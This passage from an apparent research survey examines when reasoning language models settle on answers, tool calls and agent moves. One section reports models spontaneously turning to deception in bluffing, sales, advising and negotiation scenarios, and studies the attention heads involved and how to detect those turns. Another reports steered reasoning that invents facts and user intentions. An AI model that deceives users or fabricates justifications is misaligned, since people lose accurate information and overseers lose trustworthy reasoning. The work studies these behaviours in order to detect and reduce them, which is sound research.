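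GPT-OSS-20B alone went from 28% at medium reasoning effort to 52% at high effort. Scalena and colleagues ran it at medium effort, so part of what they attribute to the model family may come from the effort setting. Most likely, difficulty mainly determines whether a model needs to reason, while the model and its settings strongly influence how long it continues afterwards.

### From "readable early" to "decided early"

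An early probe reading may reflect a guess that later reasoning would overturn. In another of Boppana and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-R1 had to give the output of a Python 3 print command. The probe's confidence in one option rose to 90%, but that option was correct only for Python 2. At step 38, the difference between the versions appeared in the written reasoning, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer.

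Boppana and colleagues found that the probe's confidence was well calibrated, so an answer with 90% confidence should be right about nine times in ten. When they stopped DeepSeek-R1 at 95% confidence on MMLU-Redux, they kept 97% of its accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. But some confident readings from even a well-calibrated probe will be wrong, and further reasoning may correct them.

Forced answering has a different weakness: it can create the answer it is supposed to reveal. A model that gives four options probabilities of 30%, 25%, 25% and 20% has barely any preference, but it still has to pick one. If the first option stays slightly ahead, the model's forced answers will look stable. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the words they add push the model to commit when it might have kept deliberating. Their confidence threshold helps separate weak guesses from strong ones, and varying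 it did not change their conclusions.

The score in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* is a milder form of forcing. Early in a run, the model would almost never write either verdict next, but the score can still pass the threshold. For example, if "yes" has a probability of 0.00008 and "no" 0.00001, the score is 2.1, which passes. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the exact wording mattered by scoring the bare words "yes" and "no" as well as the full final line. In the stricter templates, the two versions favoured the same verdict in 89% to 100% of cases. They describe the score as a preference between specified phrases and don't claim that it measures a general belief.

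Probes are a useful check on forced answering because they don't require the model to answer early. In DeepSeek-R1, both methods showed a large gap on MMLU-Redux and almost none on GPQA-Diamond, so forcing alone probably didn't produce the difference. However, the probe was trained to predict the final answer, so it can detect evidence that makes an answer likely before the model has chosen it.

Another problem with definitions that use the last change is that nobody can identify it until the reasoning ends. Zhang and colleagues tested a rule that used only the text so far. It stopped when the score's absolute value was at least 2 and the score had favoured the same verdict for three tokens. In the invented run, it could have stopped near token 8 with the wrong answer. It predicted the final verdict 51–52% of the time in the three original parity conditions, about as well as a coin toss,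 and 95% of the time on the comparison task.

More careful rules can work. With the stricter templates, rules chosen on some runs predicted 89–100% of verdicts on other runs. On the parity tasks, these rules did not trigger until at least 65% of the way through the run. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to detect when an answer was final. Stopping GPT-OSS-20B after the probe indicated a final answer five times in a row kept 98% of the model's accuracy on mathematics problems and cut its reasoning by 26%. These results show that settling can be detected, but later than the retrospective definitions suggest.

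Some text will also follow the last change purely by chance. If a trace contains k changes at random points, the expected share of text after the last one is

1/(k + 1)

or 50% for one change and 33% for two. In Datta and colleagues' multiple-choice results for Qwen3-4B, traces whose answer changed had about 1.8 changes on average, and 43% of the text came after the last. Random timing would give between 35% and 50%, so this figure is not evidence that the answer settles unusually early. On mathematics problems, there were about 2.1 changes and 52% of the text came afterwards, slightly above the 32–50% that random timing would give. The stronger evidence for early settling in this study is the large number of questions on which the answer never changed at all.

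To test whether a model resists contrary arguments once it has committed to an answer, one could add the same argument before and after the supposed point of commitment. A fair test would make the model answer the same number of sentences after each insertion, so that it had equal time to correct early and late errors. Existing evidence suggests that late arguments can still change the answer. Misleading reasoning overturned answers that Cox and colleagues could read in advance, some of GPT-OSS's answers changed when numbers after the commitment boundary were altered, and inserted arguments reversed some of its refusals.

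## Choosing actions over several steps

Many language models now act as agents that call tools, move through environments and negotiate over several steps. Each action the model takes, and any text it writes along the way, changes what it reads next. A model that sticks to a course of action may have stored a decision internally, or it may be choosing again at each step and reading text that favors the same choice.

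### Calling a tool

A model with access to tools has to choose between calling one and replying directly. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) looks for this choice in two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. It uses two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL, in which an available tool suits some requests but not others.

The best linear probes trained on the activity just before the first token of reasoning predicted whether the model would call a tool with an AUC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks. Accuracy dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was close to perfect by the end. The early prediction matched the final one more than 80% of the time.

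A probe can usually predict whether the model will call a tool before the reasoning starts. However, the requests in BFCL that need no tool are ones that no available tool fits, so a probe that detected only whether a tool fits would predict the model's behaviour well, even if the model had not yet chosen.

The researchers then steered the models towards or away from tool calls, using the difference between the models' average activity before tool calls and their average activity before other replies. Each figure in the table comes from 100 new examples at the strongest steering setting.

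| Model and benchmark | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The paper's summary gives the range as 7% to 79%. Steering along a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no choices, so general disruption probably doesn't explain the effect.

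A high rate shows that the direction affects the choice, but it also suggests that the choice was not yet final. When steering induced a tool call in 79% of cases, the model's earlier leaning against a call was detectable but could still be reversed. A low rate is ambiguous, because the model may have decided firmly or the intervention may have been weak. In Qwen on When2Call, the rate of induced calls rose from 16% to 62% when the researchers tripled the steering strength. In GLM on the same benchmark, the rate of prevented calls stayed near 10% at every strength, so the direction may have little control over that choice. The range of rates therefore doesn't measure the share of decisions the models had already made.

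As in Cox and colleagues' experiments, the steering continued through the reply, so it could have changed the choice after the reasoning began. Another result suggests that the reasoning matters. The strongest steering induced tool calls in 62% of Qwen's When2Call examples with reasoning on, compared with 29% with it off. But reasoning also makes replies longer, which gives the steering more tokens to act on.

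When steering changed the model's choice, its reasoning often justified the new choice. In one example, a user asked Qwen to play "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Qwen normally explained that it couldn't play the song, but under steering it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Two other language models, told which reply was steered, classified such changes. They agreed on 58 of the tool calls that steering induced in Qwen on When2Call, and judged that Qwen had invented facts, settings or user intentions in 53 of them. The reasoning therefore gave a false account of why Qwen called the tool, though it may still have contributed to the call, since Qwen read each invented reason before acting.

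### Moving through a grid

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked an agent's preferences while it reasoned about a move. The agent, GPT-OSS-20B, had to collect a key and pass through a locked door to reach a goal on a 9-by-9 grid drawn in text. At each step, the prompt showed the whole grid and whether the agent held the key, but none of its earlier moves or reasoning. The agent then reasoned and chose left, right, up or down.

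The researchers interrupted the reasoning at up to 80 points per decision and compared the logits of the four moves at each point. This is a form of the forced answering described in the last section. They defined commitment as the first point after which the leading move stayed the same.

Across 1,276 decisions, the leading move changed an average of 6.0 times before the model committed to one. The model committed at a median of 49% of the way through its reasoning. The probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the final quarter. The rise was almost the same at points before the text had proposed any move, so it does not only reflect the model naming a move and then repeating it.

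If six changes fell at random points, about 14% of the text would follow the last change, according to the formula in the previous section. The observed median was 51%. The comparison is rough because the number of changes varied between decisions, but changes did become rarer. The chance that the leading move differed at the next point fell from 13.3% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 1.9% in the last tenth. The preference settled gradually, and even when the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, there was an 8.9% chance of a later change.

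The text changed around commitment too. GPT-OSS-20B itself labelled the sentences, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

| What the sentence does | Before commitment | After commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Reads or reconstructs the grid | 68% | 29% |
| Works on the solution | 25% | 45% |
| States a conclusion or answer | 1% | 12% |

Some change would occur anyway as the model moves from reading to answering, so the researchers compared the real commitment points with positions taken from other traces of similar length. Reading fell and problem-solving rose by more than this comparison predicted, but conclusions did not rise by more than predicted. So although the leading move no longer changed, the later text was not simply a write-up of a finished decision.

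### What the gap between belief and action consists of

An agent can make a bad move because it misreads the grid, prefers the wrong outcome, or fails to act on what it represents. Okcu and colleagues tried to separate these causes.

The researchers estimated the agent's beliefs with probes for its position, the key and the door. In separate runs, they asked the model questions such as whether the square to its left was a wall. To estimate its preferences, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which assigns each state a value so that the observed moves tend to lead to high-value states.

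The belief-action gap is the value the agent gives up by not making the best single move under its own estimated belief:

gap = (highest average value of any move) − (average value of the chosen move)

In this invented case, the probes give a 60% chance that the agent is at square X and a 40% chance that it is at Y.

| Move | Value if at X | Value if at Y | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 1 | 3.4 |
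| Left | 2 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Right | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Down | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |

If the agent moves left, the gap is 3.4 − 2.8 = 0.6. An agent that knew which square it was on would go up at X and left at Y, for an average of 4.6. The difference of 1.2 between 3.4 and 4.6 comes from not knowing the square, so it doesn't count towards the gap.

After reasoning, the moves were more consistent with the estimated beliefs, with the average gap falling from 0.467 to 0.268. But those beliefs became less precise. The probes identified the exact position in 34.8% of new states before reasoning and 13.1% after.

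Both parts of this result should be read with caution. The second set of probes read only the last three tokens of reasoning, and the model could still look back at the grid, so it had not necessarily lost track of its position. The researchers also fitted separate value models before and after reasoning, which predicted 29.2% and 45.2% of moves in new states, respectively, compared with 25% for uniform guessing. Part of the smaller gap may therefore come from a better fit.

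The model's answers to questions are more direct evidence that correct information does not always guide the move. In three cases where the agent walked into a wall, the model correctly reported that the way was blocked. The researchers also compared 682 changes of the leading move, from a larger set, with the model's answers to six questions about the grid. Any of the answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only 14 of these changes. Most changes of the leading move therefore did not come from correcting one of these facts, though the model may have been revising its route or something else that the questions didn't cover.

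### Changing the words or the activity

Okcu and colleagues then tried to redirect the agent by changing either its text or its internal activity. After each change, they forced the agent to choose immediately.

| Change | Choices that switched to the intended move |
|---|---|
| Substitute most of the reasoning from another decision | 68.9% |
| Add a sentence favouring the second-placed move, eventual move below 0.7 | 100% |
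| Add the same sentence, eventual move at 0.95 or above | 62.5% |
| Steer the last 12 reasoning tokens towards a move | 3.6% |
| Replace all activity at those tokens in one layer | 20.8% |

The added sentence claimed that, on a second look at the grid, the other move was correct. A neutral sentence changed the leading move in only 9.6% of cases. Resistance to the added sentence grew with the model's confidence, which is closer to commitment than stability alone. But the added sentence usually changed even very confident preferences. The model had no chance to reject the false claim before answering, so the figures may overstate how often it would have made the wrong move.

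Steering did no better than a random direction, and replacing all the activity at the last 12 tokens worked much less often than changing the text. A transformer computes its activity from the text, so substituting new reasoning changes both, and the experiment doesn't show that the decision was in the words rather than the activity. The activity edits left the rest of the reasoning in place, and the model could recompute its original preference from that text.

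Researchers could test whether an agent acts on a decision stored in its activity or on one it rereads in its written reasoning. Suppose the agent's activity at the end of the prompt favours "left", and its reasoning later contains the words "left looks best". If the agent relies on the stored preference, changing the activity at the end of the prompt should change its move even when the later words stay the same. If it relies on the words, that edit should have little effect, but replacing "left" with "right" in the text should change the move. Researchers would have to hold the earlier activity fixed during the second test.

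Random sampling can also settle a choice that the model had not made in advance. If the model gives two possible next sentences equal probability, its activity before that point reflects only the even split. Sampling then picks one sentence, and the model continues from text that favours one course. Studies that look for the moment a model turns to deception need to account for this, because sampling may have produced the turn.

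### Turning to deception

In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) studied four reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters in five situations where deception is advantageous. The prompts did not include instructions to deceive.

| Environment | Model's role | What counts as deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Bluff | Card player who places cards face down | Announcing a rank that doesn't match the cards |
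| Maze Guide | Guide who earns money for each instruction | Recommending a move that isn't on a shortest path |
| Investment Advisor | Adviser who earns commission | Recommending the product with the highest commission and the worst prospects |
| Car Sales | Seller who knows the car's defects | Concealing a defect |
| Offer Negotiation | Candidate for a job | Falsely claiming to have a better offer |

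These labels follow from the rules of each environment, so nobody has to judge whether a reply is deceptive. They don't establish intent, because a maze guide that makes an honest mistake gets the same label as one that prolongs the route for money. The prompt lists the shortest moves, which should make such mistakes rarer.

To find when a model turned to deception, the researchers cut its reasoning after a sentence, generated 50 continuations from that point and counted how many ended deceptively. If p(k) is that share after sentence k, the sentence changes it by

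Δ(k) = p(k) − p(k−1)

They called a sentence a deceptive commitment juncture if it raised the share of deceptive continuations by more than 0.3. If 15 of 50 continuations are deceptive before a sentence and 40 of 50 are deceptive after it, the share rises from 0.3 to 0.8 and the sentence qualifies. The model finishes its reasoning in each continuation, so it can still change course after that sentence, as it does in 10 of the 50 here.

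Junctures appeared in 58.2% of deceptive traces from R1-Distill Qwen-7B but only 16.0% of those from GPT-OSS-20B. In traces without one, the chance of deception may have risen gradually or started high. On average, the first juncture came 57% to 67% of the way through the reasoning, depending on the model.

#### The attention heads

The researchers paired each deceptive sentence with an honest one that the same model had written after the same text. The model's activity was therefore identical until sampling picked different words. This earlier activity could have made deception more likely, but it could not have determined the choice.

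They then ran the deceptive sentence through the model while replacing the output of selected attention heads with those heads' output on the honest sentence. They ranked the heads by estimated effect and took the smallest set that at least halved the deceptive sentence's average probability per token in Bluff. The sets ranged from 8 heads in R1-Distill Llama-8B (0.8% of the total) to 128 in GPT-OSS-20B (8.3%).

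They tested the same sets of heads on new Bluff examples and on the other four environments. The probability per token fell by 45.5% to 75.4% in Bluff and by 30.7% to 77.3% elsewhere. Random sets of the same size usually lowered it by less than 15%, but by about 27% in GPT-OSS. Using output from deceptive sentences in unrelated traces was also less effective than using output from the matched honest sentence.

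The transfer to other environments shows that the heads matter beyond card games. It is less certain that they produce deception, because the test measures the probability of one particular sentence. Halving the probability per token makes a 20-token sentence about a million times less likely, but the model could still write a different lie. Pushing the same heads in an average deceptive direction, a control that should not discourage deception, still lowered the probability per token by 50.6% for GPT-OSS in the other environments. A stricter control would use the heads' output on a second deceptive sentence that followed the same text.

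Merrill and Srivastava also measured behaviour in R1-Distill Qwen-7B. In each environment, they took ten starting points where deception was likely and steered the selected heads towards honesty for the first 50 tokens after the cut. The share of deceptive outcomes fell in every environment, from 63.0% to 51.9% on average. This is the better test of whether the heads affect deception, and the measured effect is much smaller. The researchers note that the model could return to deception once the steering stopped.

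Classifiers trained to detect junctures in four environments and tested on the fifth performed near chance when they used the words of the reasoning, with AUCs of 0.47 to 0.54. Classifiers that used attention patterns together with internal activity scored 0.70 to 0.76. Something internal therefore accompanies junctures in different environments, but not reliably enough to identify each one.

### Answers the model finds in its own turn

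A model's earlier answers can influence its later ones even when nobody asks it to be consistent. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) measured this in 22 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each conversation contained two yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as "Is chess a sport?" followed by "Is chess physically demanding?". The 3,600 ordered pairs of questions covered 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups.

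Armstrong wrote the first answer into the model's turn, as "Yes" in one run and "No" in the other. The two conversations differed in exactly one token, so any difference in the second answer must come from that token. The effect, which Armstrong calls coupling, is

κ = (log-odds of "yes" after "Yes") − (log-odds of "yes" after "No")

If the log-odds of "yes" to the second question are 1.2 after "Yes" and −0.3 after "No", the coupling is 1.5. A negative coupling means that "yes" to the second question is less likely after "Yes" than after "No".

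In Llama-3.1-8B, only 19% of pairs had a positive coupling, while in Qwen3-0.6B all of them did. Some negative couplings make sense, since a person who calls chess a sport may be less inclined to call it mainly a hobby. But every model got the same questions, so the questions' meaning can't explain the differences between models. Armstrong's term "self-commitment" can mislead, because giving an answer often makes a model less likely to repeat it.

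#### One direction, many readers

For each question, Armstrong subtracted the activity at the answer token after "No" from the activity after "Yes". The resulting directions shared a large component across topics. Pairs of questions with more similar directions tended to have more positive coupling, with rank correlations of 0.43 to 0.85 on new examples.

The attention heads that read this signal varied much more. In the three models without instruction tuning and the three smallest instruction-tuned models, ten heads carried the whole effect. In the two largest models, the top ten carried only 28% to 40% of it. Instruction tuning also reversed the direction of the effect on more questions. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, changing the system prompt alone reversed most of the couplings. The coupling was positive for 81% of pairs when the prompt described the model as a helpful assistant, but for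 only 12% when it told the model to answer as a survey respondent.

The same recorded answer can therefore have opposite effects, depending on how later components use it. A probe that detected the answer would not show which effect to expect.

#### Removing the record

Armstrong then replaced each model's activity along the shared direction with an average value, at every token and throughout the layers where later tokens read the answer. This left at most 17% of the coupling in any model, while removing a random direction left most or all of it.

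At first, this seemed to damage some models badly. In Gemma-2-27B, it raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of 15.4. Most of the damage came from changing the first token of the text, to which many models direct a large share of their attention. When Armstrong left that token unchanged, perplexity rose by at most 1.3% in 18 of the 19 instruction-tuned models and by 10% in Gemma-2-27B, while the coupling stayed low.

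Removing the direction still affected more than the memory of the first answer. Even when the edit skipped the first token, Qwen3-4B kept the same answer on only 66% of questions asked alone, and Qwen3-1.7B on 60%. These questions had no earlier answer before them, so the direction must also affect a model's general tendency to say yes or no. Because the edit covered the second question too, the loss of coupling doesn't show that the models had stored the first answer in a dedicated memory. A narrower edit, at the first answer's token in a single layer, left between 16% and 88% of the coupling in the instruction-tuned models. By that layer, part of the answer had often already reached later tokens.

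These couplings come from the model reading an answer in its own turn, much as it might read one that a user or tool had proposed. They can't reflect an earlier decision that persisted, because Armstrong chose the first answers. Answers the model generates should affect later ones in the same way, since identical text produces identical activity whether the model or a researcher supplied the answer. But half of the inserted answers were ones the model was less likely to give, so the average effect of its real answers could differ.
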